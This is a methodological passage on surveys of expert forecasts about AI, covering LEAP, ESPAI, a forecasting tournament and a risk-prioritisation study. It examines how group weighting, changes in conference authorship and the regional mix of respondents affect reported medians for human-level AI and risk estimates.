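Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the same people answered for several years and several levels of probability, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. The groups were also small. Two groups of 60 have to differ by about half a standard deviation for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results are therefore evidence against large differences, such as economists being far more sceptical than everyone else, but the survey could easily have missed moderate ones.

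Like the AGI question, some other LEAP questions ask panellists to predict how the panel itself will vote. LEAP earlier asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objects that the predicted share of panellists and the probability of rapid progress are different quantities.

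A forecast of how a panel will vote can differ from the forecaster's own probability that the event will happen. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks 80% of panellists would recognise it if it happened and 5% would wrongly report it if it didn't. On average, they should expect 27.5% of the panel to report rapid progress (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5). If they instead give their median forecast, they will answer 5%, since they think rapid progress probably won't happen. The make-up of the panel also affects these questions twice, because it determines who makes the forecast and who later decides whether it came true.

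### How group sizes set "the median expert"

Policy researchers made up 97 of the 277 experts (35%) in LEAP's second survey. That share reflects how many people the recruiters approached and how many agreed to take part, not the size of the profession or how much its members know. As a hypothetical example of why this matters, suppose each expert had named the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and had chosen 2040, 2050 or 2060.

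| Group | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 15 | 12 | 36 | 63 |
| Industry staff | 33 | 9 | 15 | 57 |
| Economists | 18 | 15 | 27 | 60 |
| Policy researchers | 78 | 12 | 7 | 97 |
| All | 144 | 48 | 85 | 277 |

With everyone pooled as recruited, the median is the 139th answer. Since 144 people chose 2040, the median expert expects HLMI in 2040.

The team weights the groups equally by averaging their percentages. The shares that chose 2040 are 24% of computer scientists, 58% of industry staff, 30% of economists and 80% of policy researchers. The average is 48%, just under half, so the median moves to 2050. Among computer scientists alone, only 27 of 63 chose 2040 or 2050, and the median is 2060.

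The team could therefore publish any of three dates, ten years apart, from the same answers. The mix of people recruited could also have changed the result, even if no one had chosen weights. With 97 computer scientists and 63 policy researchers, and opinion within each group split as before, only 45% of the pool would have chosen 2040, and the pooled median would have been 2050.

The median jumps from 2040 to 2050 partly because many people give the same round-number answer, which can make a median move sharply. The average moves much less, from 2047.9 with everyone pooled to 2048.6 with equal weights, though it is 2053.3 for computer scientists alone. Equal weighting cuts the policy researchers' share by ten percentage points, so even if they expected HLMI ten years earlier than everyone else, it would move the average by only about one year. With group sizes like LEAP's, whether a group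 is included usually matters more than its exact weight.

LEAP's published expert medians give the four groups equal weight. With the second wave's 57 industry answers and 97 policy answers, each industry answer counts 1.7 times as much as each policy answer. One advantage of equal weighting is that a group keeps its influence when its members drop out at a different rate from the others. Between the second and third waves, the number of completed surveys fell by 7.2% among policy researchers and 1.7% among economists.

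Giving each profession equal weight doesn't make the result more representative of AI experts as a whole, since nobody knows what share of them should be economists. It reflects a judgment that each profession deserves an equal say. That is sensible for a panel meant to resemble the people a government might consult, but would be strange for a survey of AI researchers. ESPAI counts every conference author equally, which avoids this choice but gives large conferences more influence than small ones.

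LEAP also adjusts for traits that cut across professions, such as age, experience and region. Of its respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and concern about AI risk is common in it. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. The adjustments brought the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and the share of laboratory staff to 16%. They typically left the experts' medians unchanged, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. This suggests that the imbalances LEAP could measure did little to distort the results, though weighting can't correct for differences of opinion that are unrelated to the measured traits.

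### Three medians for one risk

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the groups disagreed so much that a combined figure would have hidden the main result. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk, more than 12 times the superforecasters' figure.

Karger and colleagues recruited the specialists by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, including some at companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, then screened those who expressed interest. They chose 80 specialists, including 32 AI experts and 15 general experts on existential risk, and added 89 superforecasters.

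The AI experts were therefore volunteers for a months-long tournament about existential risk, and had probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers. About 42% of all the specialists said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The AI experts' 3% estimate is useful to compare with the superforecasters' estimate, but it isn't a reliable measure of what the AI research community thinks.

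If the organisers had pooled the three groups, superforecasters would have made up 89 of the 136 people and had most of the influence on the median. Weighting the groups equally would have given the 15 existential risk specialists as much influence as all 89 superforecasters. The groups' accuracy on settled questions gave no basis for choosing between these options, since superforecasters and specialists scored almost equally well. Separate medians show the disagreement and let readers who trust one group more use its figure.

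### Experts who rate only their own field

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists said which of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about, and rated the severity and likelihood of harm only for those. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The team recruited from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through a public form where people nominated themselves or through outreach in professional networks, and the team has no response rate for them. All respondents needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

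It makes sense to ask cybersecurity specialists about cyberattacks and not about labour markets, but then a different panel rates each risk. Suppose one group gives cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe and another gives fraud 10%. If the first group would also have given fraud 20%, and the second would also have given cyberattacks 10%, cyberattacks rank higher only because of who rated each risk. If the two groups were equally large and had both rated both risks, each risk would have averaged 15%.

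This could easily affect the order of the study's leading risks. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each had an average severity of 3.49 on a five-point scale, while false information, in fifth place, had 3.44. False information could have ranked first if its panel had been slightly more pessimistic.

Saeri and colleagues report that, if current practices continue, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 18 figures come from 18 overlapping panels, so it would be wrong to attribute this judgement to all 272 experts. The figures also can't be added up to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability.

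People may also choose a field because they find its dangers especially serious. If all specialists exaggerate the risk they study equally, their estimates are too high but the ranking of risks is still right. The ranking can also be wrong if some specialists exaggerate more than others.

All participants answered one common question, which asked them to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. The different panels may explain part of that gap, but concern about a risk is also different from a rating of its severity. A better check would be to have every participant rate the severity of two or three common risks as well as those in their own field. The team could then see which panels gave higher ratings overall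 and adjust for it.

### What to decide before recruiting

A group's name should match the rule for joining it. LEAP's policy researchers come from institutions as different as the Brookings Institution, AI Now and the Future of Life Institute, so the median for "policy" depends on how many people each institution supplies. A team that wants to know what frontier staff think needs a group limited to them. It would need about 250 people in each of two groups, roughly four times as many as LEAP has, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between them.

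Many people belong to two groups, such as a professor who works part-time for an AI company. Müller and Bostrom counted such people twice. LEAP assigns each person to one group by their main job, which is simpler, but a well-known academic who joined a company last month counts as industry. A team could instead include people with two roles in both groups' results and give them half weight in each when it combines the groups. The team should record both roles under any rule, so that it can test whether the choice of rule changes the results.

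The team should choose the weights before it sees any answers, so that it can't pick the ones that give the most striking headline. It should also publish the number of people and the spread of answers in each group, because readers can't work out a reweighted median from the groups' medians alone.

A combined figure is useful when the groups roughly agree, as LEAP's professions do, because it is based on more people than any one group's result. The team should describe it in full at least once, for example as "the median of four equally weighted groups", and show how much it changes under other reasonable weights. When one group's estimate is 12 times another's, the team should publish only the separate figures.

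## Measuring how conference authorship has changed since 2015

In 2016, ESPAI's team contacted 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015. The 2022 round used the same rule, and the 2021 conferences produced a list of about 8,600 people. Even if everyone on the first list had also been on the second, they would have made up only 19% of it. Most people on the second list were therefore new, so comparing the rounds requires knowing how the newcomers differ from earlier authors.

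### Papers, people and attendees

Conferences publish much more about their papers than about the people who write them. The NeurIPS figures in the table below come from *NIPS statistics* by Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference data (NIPS was the conference's abbreviation until 2018), except for 2019, which comes from the conference's own analysis, and 2025, which comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The ICML figures come from Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning* for 2015, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2019 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* for 2019 and 2025, and a fact sheet from ICML (2026). The ICLR figures come from Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* for 2024 and a fact sheet from ICLR (2026) for later years.

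| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers | Share accepted | Survey that used these authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 22% | ESPAI 2016 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 21% | Zhang and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 1,428 | 21% | – |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 26% | ESPAI 2022 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 26% | ESPAI 2023 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 26% | ESPAI 2024 |
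| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% | – |
| ICML 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26% | ESPAI 2016 |
| ICML 2019 | 3,424 | 773 | 23% | – |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% | – |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% | – |
| ICLR 2024 | about 7,300 | 2,260 | 31% | – |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% | – |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% | – |

NeurIPS accepted 13 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2015. ICML accepted 24 times as many in 2026 as in 2015, and twice as many as in 2025. NeurIPS 2026 takes place in December, and the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) does not include the number of submissions or accepted papers for the main conference.

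Submission counts depend on when they are taken. *Impressions from NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver* (Coadou, 2020) reports 9,185 submissions, of which 6,743 remained after an initial filter and 6,614 at the time of decisions. The 1,428 accepted papers are therefore 15.5%, 21.2% or 21.6% of submissions. The choice makes a bigger difference at ICLR. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 27.4%, but authors had withdrawn 5,042 papers, and the conference accepted 38.9% of those that reached a decision. Counts of accepted papers vary much less. Four counts for ICLR 2026 all fall between 5,343 and 5,357. Accepted papers are also more useful to count here because survey teams build their lists from them.

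Counts of distinct people are much rarer. *What we learned from NeurIPS 2019 data* (NeurIPS, 2019) reports 15,920 authors across 6,743 submissions, after merging duplicate profiles. That is 2.4 people per submission, but the average paper has more names than that because the count includes each person only once, however many papers they submitted. If the average paper had four authors, the submissions would contain about 27,000 names, and each person would appear on an average of 1.7 papers. The 15,920 also includes people whose papers the conference rejected, so a survey list drawn from that year's accepted papers would be far shorter. The 2026 fact sheets from ICML and ICLR count papers and attendees but not authors.

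The survey lists fill some of this gap. The 1,634 people contacted in 2016 came from 673 papers, which is also 2.4 people per paper. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 people, which looks like an incomplete list of the 2018 authors. NeurIPS accepted 1,009 papers that year, so even if ICML accepted only 270, as it did in 2015, the two conferences should have had about 3,100 authors at that ratio. The sample was also unbalanced. Of the 296 people whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues used, 198 had published at ICML and 108 at NeurIPS (10 at both), although NeurIPS was probably the larger conference, since ICML accepted only 773 papers even in 2019. NeurIPS authors may have been missing from the list or less willing to answer.

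ESPAI's 2024 list has a similar problem. It had 19,874 people, thousands of them included by mistake, compared with 20,066 on the 2023 list. But NeurIPS had accepted 20% more papers. Unless the other five venues shrank a lot, the 2024 list covered a smaller share of its target population than the 2023 list did.

Attendance is a poor substitute for a count of authors. ICLR had 11,137 participants in 2025 and 9,954 in 2026, a fall of 11%, while the number of accepted papers rose by 45%. ICML had 10,806 participants in 2020, when it was entirely online, and 7,103 two years later. Attendance depends on the location, the price, the size of the hall and whether people can watch from home. Synced's *NeurIPS 2019 the numbers* (2019) reports 13,000 registrations for that conference, but Coadou notes that people had to win a lottery to buy a ticket. In 2026 ICML sold out, with 20,456 people there in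 person. Many attendees have no paper at the conference, and many authors stay at home while a colleague presents, so a survey of attendees and a survey of authors from the same conference can reach quite different people.

### Why most of the names are new

Suppose 1,000 people publish at a conference and three years later 2,000 do. If 40% of the original authors still publish there, they make up 400 of the 2,000, or one in five. The other 1,600 are new and 600 of the original authors have left, so newcomers outnumber those who left by almost three to one.

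The share of the new pool that was also in the old one equals the share of old authors who return divided by the ratio of the new pool's size to the old one's. The table uses four real growth rates and invented return rates. Every row except the one for ESPAI's lists assumes that the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers.

| Growth | 20% return | 40% return | 60% return | Everyone returns |
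|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 times (ICLR papers, 2025 to 2026) | 14% | 28% | 41% | 69% |
| 2 times (ICML papers, 2025 to 2026) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5.3 times (ESPAI lists from the 2015 and 2021 conferences) | 4% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| 13 times (NeurIPS papers, 2015 to 2025) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The last column is the most useful because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how many people return. If the number of authors doubled along with the papers, at least half of ICML's 2026 authors had no paper there in 2025. Not all of them were beginners. Someone who publishes every second year would be missing from the 2025 list, and an experienced researcher may have published elsewhere. Comparing two years' lists therefore overstates how many people have entered or left the field.

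Growth on this scale makes the average author less experienced even though everyone who stays gains experience. In the example, suppose the original 1,000 authors had worked in the field for eight years on average. If the 400 who stay are typical, they average 11 years by the end. If the 1,600 newcomers average three years, the whole pool averages 4.6 years.

The pool can grow this way only because conferences accept a roughly constant share of submissions, so they accept more papers when they receive more. If NeurIPS had accepted 403 papers in 2025, as it did in 2015, its acceptance rate would have been 1.9%. A steady acceptance rate doesn't prove that the standard has stayed the same, since the best quarter of a larger set of submissions could be better or worse than the best quarter of a smaller one.

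In the 2019 analysis, three quarters of that year's submitting authors were not among the people NeurIPS invited to review papers or supervise the reviewing. The lack of an invitation is only a rough sign of inexperience, but most established authors would expect one. About 40% of the uninvited authors also had no invited co-author. Their papers made up nearly 30% of submissions, but NeurIPS accepted only about one in ten of them, roughly 200 papers, or 14% of those accepted. Most of the other 86% presumably had at least one invited author. People with no established co-author are therefore much rarer on a survey list drawn from accepted papers than among submitting authors. Newcomers mostly reach the survey list by writing a paper with someone who is already known.

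Larger teams add to this. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, each by a professor and two students. Every professor is on four papers and every student is on one, so there are 250 professors and 2,000 students, and professors make up 11% of the authors. If each paper gains two more students, there are 4,000 students and the professors' share falls to 6%. The pool of authors grows by 89%, with the same number of papers. This change would have less effect on a survey that samples papers instead of people, because a professor is still on every paper.

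The pool of area chairs, who supervise reviewers and recommend decisions, has also changed quickly. ICLR had 823 in 2025 and 1,634 in 2026, so even if all 823 had stayed, almost half of the 2026 group would have been new to the role. A survey team that treats being an area chair as proof of seniority, or requires experience as a reviewer, is therefore using a standard that changes as the field grows.

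New rules could slow some of this growth. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, by programme chairs Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, describes a limit of 20 papers for every author and one for those the conference classes as new. The limit of 20 will probably have little effect on who is on a survey list. NeurIPS calculated that a limit of 15 would have removed only 1.5% of its 2019 submissions, and people who write that many papers usually have at least one accepted. The limit on new authors could matter more. At an acceptance rate of 27%, someone who submits two papers has a 47% chance of getting at least one in, if the decisions are independent, compared with 27% for someone who submits one. Fewer newcomers might therefore appear among ICLR's authors in 2027, and a drop from 2026 could reflect the new limit rather than a change in who enters the field.

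### Where authors work and where they trained

The researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed the institutions listed on 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026. Mainland China accounted for 43.7% of the papers, the United States for 31.9%, Hong Kong for 7.7% and Europe for 5.3%, according to *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The article describes this as the first time China had moved well ahead of the United States.

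These are shares of papers, and they depend on how the analysis counted papers with authors in several countries, which the article doesn't explain. A paper by three people in Beijing and one in Boston could count in full for both countries, as three quarters Chinese and one quarter American, or only for its first author's country. If joint papers counted in full for every country, the shares would probably total well over 100%. The four published shares total 88.6%, and Singapore and South Korea together contributed more than Europe did, so the analysis more likely split each paper or assigned it to one place.

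Programs can also make errors when they read affiliations. Paper Copilot warns that its country charts rely on affiliations read this way, and that missing or ambiguous ones may appear as blanks. These blanks distort comparisons between countries unless they are equally common in every country.

Attendees came from a different mix of countries than papers did. In 2026, 24% of ICLR's participants came from the United States and 18% from China, though China had more papers. The United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland together accounted for 12% of participants, more than twice the share of papers from all of Europe. The conference was in Rio de Janeiro, and Brazil had 377 participants, more than Canada.

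The mix also depends on how selective the list is. ICLR chose only 224 papers for talks in 2026, and about 40% of them came from American institutions and 30% from Chinese ones. A team that recruits from the top-rated papers, as LEAP did for some of its computer scientists, will therefore probably have a larger share of people in the United States in its sample than a team that invites every author.

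None of these figures shows where people trained. A researcher who earned a first degree in Beijing and now works at Stanford counts as American in a table of affiliations, but as trained in Asia in ESPAI's comparisons. The difference matters because people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compared.

The surveys give some idea of how the share of researchers with a first degree from Asia has changed. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, 84 replied. Of these, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, which puts the share among all 352 at about 25%. Among ESPAI's 2023 respondents it was about 39%. The increase is probably real, but part of it may come from the four venues ESPAI added in 2023. The 39% also covers only people whom the team could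 assign to a region.

Politics can change the mix of authors quickly. In March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that barred submissions from organisations under certain US sanctions, including 873 Chinese entities. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped taking applications to fund travel to the conference and said it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations. NeurIPS apologised within days and changed the handbook.

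It isn't yet clear how many authors stayed away. If, for example, 40% of NeurIPS authors would normally work in China and a quarter of them stayed away, the Chinese share would fall to 33%. A survey of NeurIPS authors would then miss some of the people who tend to expect HLMI soonest. Many of them might submit to ICLR or AAAI instead, so a survey that also sampled those conferences could still reach them.

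### Employers and gender

Industry's share of authors is hard to track over time because someone has to classify every affiliation. In 2019, about 70% of NeurIPS reviewers and area chairs came from universities, but they were a selected minority of the community. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists the most common affiliations among authors: Google (309), MIT (220), Stanford (185), Carnegie Mellon (178), Microsoft (169) and DeepMind (152). Google and DeepMind, which had the same parent company, together had 461, more than twice MIT's figure. These top entries show which institutions are prominent, but not how many authors work in industry, because they leave out hundreds of smaller institutions.

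Tsinghua University in Beijing had the most papers at ICLR 2026, with 332. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent had a combined 447, about 8% of the total if they wrote none together. These figures come from a different conference and may count different things, so they can't measure the change since 2019, but they suggest that the companies behind "industry" are changing. As frontier companies in the United States publish less, Chinese technology companies may replace them on the list. Industry's share could then stay the same while its researchers see different models and hear different forecasts at work.

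The proportion of authors who are women probably changed little, at least until 2023. NeurIPS provisionally estimated that 13% of the people who submitted papers in 2019 were women, and found six women among the 85 people with at least ten submissions. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2018, 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents were men. Women were still around one in ten of the people ESPAI surveyed. The NeurIPS estimate covers everyone who submitted a paper, while the others cover only people with accepted papers, so a difference of two or three points between them is weak evidence of change.

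### The move towards language models

By 2026, language models were the most common topic among the keywords that many authors choose for their papers. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts 1,053 uses of "Large Language Models", 726 of "LLM", 459 of "Large Language Model", 382 of "large language models" and 329 of "LLMs". Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, came next with 1,200 uses in two spellings.

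The five language-model terms add up to 2,949, but one paper can use several of them, so the number of papers using them is between 1,053 and 2,949. The site doesn't make clear whether the counts cover all submissions or only accepted papers. Based on its totals, the range is 5% to 15% of submissions or 20% to 55% of accepted papers. Many papers about language models will use none of these keywords, so the true share could be higher than even the upper figures. The counts are good evidence that language models were the most common topic, but they can't establish what share of papers were about them.

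They can't show the size of the change either, because Paper Copilot has no keywords for NeurIPS or ICML in 2019. The four most common spellings appear only 324 times at ICML 2025, but that conference was smaller and the count may be on a different basis. The ratio to reinforcement learning was about two and a half to one at both conferences, which at least suggests that they had a similar balance of topics.

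A conference's topics can also change while its people stay the same, as when someone who studied image recognition in 2018 studies language models in 2026. If ESPAI's respondents had all switched topics in this way, any difference in their forecasts would be a real change of mind, perhaps caused by what they saw in their new work. If new people had brought the new topic with them, the difference would be a composition effect. Keywords alone can't distinguish the two cases. ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, which helps, but anyone who switched recently will still name their old area.

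### Which changes could affect the answers

The shift in where authors trained is the change most likely to affect forecasts of HLMI, because forecasts differ widely between regions. Zhang and colleagues found the same regional difference in a sample that ESPAI had not recruited.

Experience has shown no clear link to HLMI forecasts. It may matter more for questions about risk, since the respondents with the longest careers were somewhat less worried in 2023. An influx of newcomers could raise the survey's figure on catastrophe even if no individual researcher became more worried.

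The evidence on subfields is indirect. ESPAI compared its old and new venues but did not separate people who work on language models from everyone else. Growth in that group would matter most if daily contact with the newest systems changes what people expect.

Answers to some questions seem to differ by gender, as they did in Pew's survey, but the proportion of women has been too steady to explain much of a change in answers between rounds. The numbers of submissions and attendees have no known link to opinion, and neither does the number of authors on a paper, except that bigger teams include more students.

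A survey team can measure most of these changes itself, because accepted papers list their authors' names and usually their employers. It can count how many people on this year's list were also on the last one. It can also take a random sample of a few hundred people and look up the year of each person's first paper and the country of their first degree. With 400 people, the margin of error on any share is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the share trained in Asia between 2016 and 2023. The team should base these measurements on everyone it invites, not just those who respond, because otherwise a change in who responds will look like a change in the field.

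## Separating a change in the sample from a change in belief

In 2016, ESPAI's combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In the 2024 round, the 50% date was 2042. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round draws a new sample, so the date can move because researchers changed their minds or because the team reached a different mix of researchers. Survey researchers call the second kind of change a *composition effect*.

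| Round | Sampled authors | HLMI forecasts | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 259 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Six venues, 2023 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, whose 2016 count includes answers they would have removed in later rounds. Portfolio gives the 2024 dates and puts the 2022 forecast for HLMI at 2059, not 2060. The difference may only be rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away.

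Comparing forecast dates is safer than comparing waiting times. Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 would have given a wait of 44 years in 2016 and 37 years in 2023 without changing their mind.

A team can try to remove the effect of a changed sample in three ways. The weakest is to compare only respondents from the same venues. A better way is to measure how the mix of respondents changed and calculate how much that shifted the results. The best is to ask the same people again.

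### Comparing the same venues

ESPAI used the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and the same six venues in 2023 and 2024, so a change of venues could have affected only the comparison between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested for this effect by separating people in the 2023 round who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58% of those who opened the survey) from those who had published only at the four added venues.

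The two groups' 50% years for HLMI differed by 0.25 years. The gap was also under 0.6 years for 34 of the other 37 milestones compared, and neither group was consistently earlier. The three larger gaps were for full automation of labour (6.3 years), beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

The paper doesn't state which group gave the earlier dates. It also describes the comparison once as the original venues against the added ones and once as the original venues against the full sample. This matters little for HLMI. Even if the 0.25 years is a difference from the full sample, the gap between the two groups is 0.25 / 0.42, or about 0.6 years, because people from the added venues make up 42% of the total.

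The true gap between the groups could be somewhat larger than the measured one. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 34 years, as estimated earlier, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is a little over three years. But even if the added authors expected HLMI 3.5 years sooner than the others, including them would have brought the 2023 date forward by only 0.42 × 3.5 = 1.5 years, compared with the 13 years it actually moved.

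This is good evidence that the new venues did not cause the fall, but it can't rule out a change in who published at the original two. Most people who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 had not published there in 2015. Both groups answered in 2023, so comparing them can't show how either differs from the researchers who published in 2015.

A team could test for that change by comparing people who entered the field at the same time. For example, it could look only at respondents who started a doctorate before 2010 and see whether their forecasts moved between rounds. This would exclude newcomers from both rounds, although some of the older researchers would have stopped publishing by the later one. ESPAI's team has looked up doctoral start dates only for a sample of respondents, so it would need to look up more to get a precise answer.

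### Splitting the change by group

When a team knows which groups its respondents belong to, it can divide a change in the average forecast into two parts. One part comes from changes in the groups' sizes and the other from changes in their forecasts. The usual method is named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955.

Suppose a group's share of the sample goes from *w*₁ to *w*₂ and its average forecast goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂. The group then contributes:

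- (*w*₂ − *w*₁) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂) / 2 to the composition effect
- (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂) / 2 to the change within groups

Adding up both parts for every group gives exactly the change in the overall average.

The composition effect can be large if the groups disagree strongly. In the 2016 round, people with first degrees from Asia put an even chance of HLMI 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Suppose a sample contains only these two groups, and the Asian-trained share rises from 40% to 55%. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average wait falls from 56.4 years to 49.8, a drop of 6.6 years (0.15 × the 44-year gap between the groups).

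Now suppose the forecasts change too, as in this invented example:

| Place of first degree | Share before | Share after | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 40% | 55% | 30 years | 24 years |
| North America | 60% | 45% | 74 years | 60 years |
| Average | – | – | 56.4 years | 40.2 years |

The average falls by 16.2 years. Kitagawa's method attributes 6.0 years of this to the change in mix and 10.2 to changes within the groups. It uses the midpoint of the old and new forecasts because the result would otherwise depend on which change is calculated first. The change in mix accounts for 6.6 years with the old forecasts and 5.4 with the new ones.

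A team can also reweight the second sample to match the first. Each Asian-trained respondent would count as 40/55, or 0.73, of a person, and each North American-trained respondent as 60/45, or 1.33. The second average then becomes 45.6 years, which is what the second sample would have given with the first sample's mix. Reweighting is easier to explain than the decomposition and works for any summary of the answers, including a median.

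#### How much the regional mix explains

The gap between regions has appeared in every survey that looked for it, but its size has varied. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with first degrees from Asia expected a wait about 38% shorter than people with first degrees from North America did. (The paper gives 49%, but its coefficient of −0.472 on a logarithmic scale converts to 38%.) Zhang and colleagues warn that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the gap between Asian-trained respondents and everyone else was 11 years. With a gap of that size, a 15-point rise in the Asian-trained share would bring the average forward by only 1.65 years.

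The share of Asian-trained respondents has probably risen by less than 15 points. It was about 25% in 2016 if we count all respondents, including the fifth or so whose region the team didn't know. If we exclude people whose region was unknown, it was about 32%. On the same basis, it was 39% in both Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and ESPAI's 2023 round. Most of the increase therefore seems to have happened before 2019, although the surveys covered different venues and had different response rates.

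These figures allow a rough breakdown of the change from 2016 to 2023. In 2016, Asian-trained respondents put HLMI in 2046, so the combined date of 2061 implies about 2068 for everyone else. In 2023, the combined date of 2047 and an 11-year gap between the two groups imply about 2040 for Asian-trained respondents and 2051 for the others.

| Source of the change, 2016 to 2023 | Effect on the 50% year |
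|---|---|
| Earlier forecasts from people trained outside Asia | about 11 years earlier |
| Earlier forecasts from people trained in Asia | about 2 years earlier |
| A larger share of people trained in Asia | about 1 year earlier |
| Total | 14 years earlier |

The estimate treats the combined dates as simple averages, which they aren't. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact Asian-trained share. If that share had started at 25%, the change in mix would still account for only about two of the 14 years. The regional mix therefore explains little of the fall since 2016. Most of the fall came from people trained outside Asia, whose forecasts started later and moved further.

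However, the first two rows of the table could reflect changes in who answered as well as changes of mind. The people trained outside Asia who answered in 2023 were mostly not the ones who answered in 2016. If new researchers from Europe and North America are more optimistic than the ones they replaced, the group's forecasts will change even if no individual changed their mind. The team could divide the sample further, for example by employer and career stage, but each group would be smaller and some differences between people would remain unmeasured.

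### Why medians and combined curves do not split exactly

Kitagawa's method is exact for averages, but the average of people's forecast dates is almost useless in these surveys. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed ESPAI's 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among the people asked how many years it would be until there was an even chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years, but the average was over 1,300 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

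ESPAI avoids this problem by averaging people's probability curves instead of their dates. The height of the combined curve in a given year is a plain average, so Kitagawa's method can split a change in it exactly. Suppose one group gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2050 and another gives it 35%. Raising the first group's share by 15 points raises the combined chance by 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 percentage points. But the year in which the combined curve crosses 50% depends on the shape of the groups' curves and isn't an average of the two groups' years.

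The earlier example, with groups at 30 and 74 years, shows how much the shape can matter. Suppose both groups are very uncertain, and each thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. Raising the first group's share from 40% to 55% then moves the combined 50% point from 50.3 years to 43.6, a change of 6.7 years, which is almost the same as with plain averages. Now suppose everyone is nearly certain of their group's date. With a share of 40%, the combined curve reaches 50% only at the second group's date, 74 years away. Raising the share to 55% moves that point to 30 years, a change of 44 years.

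Real respondents are closer to the first case because most give wide ranges, so the decomposition is a reasonable approximation for ESPAI's HLMI dates. A team that has the individual answers should instead reweight the respondents' curves and recalculate the 50% year.

A median can also jump when the answers shift only slightly. According to Portfolio, the median probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the people asked this question in 2023 had already answered 10% or more, so the median could reach 10% if that share rose by only about three percentage points.

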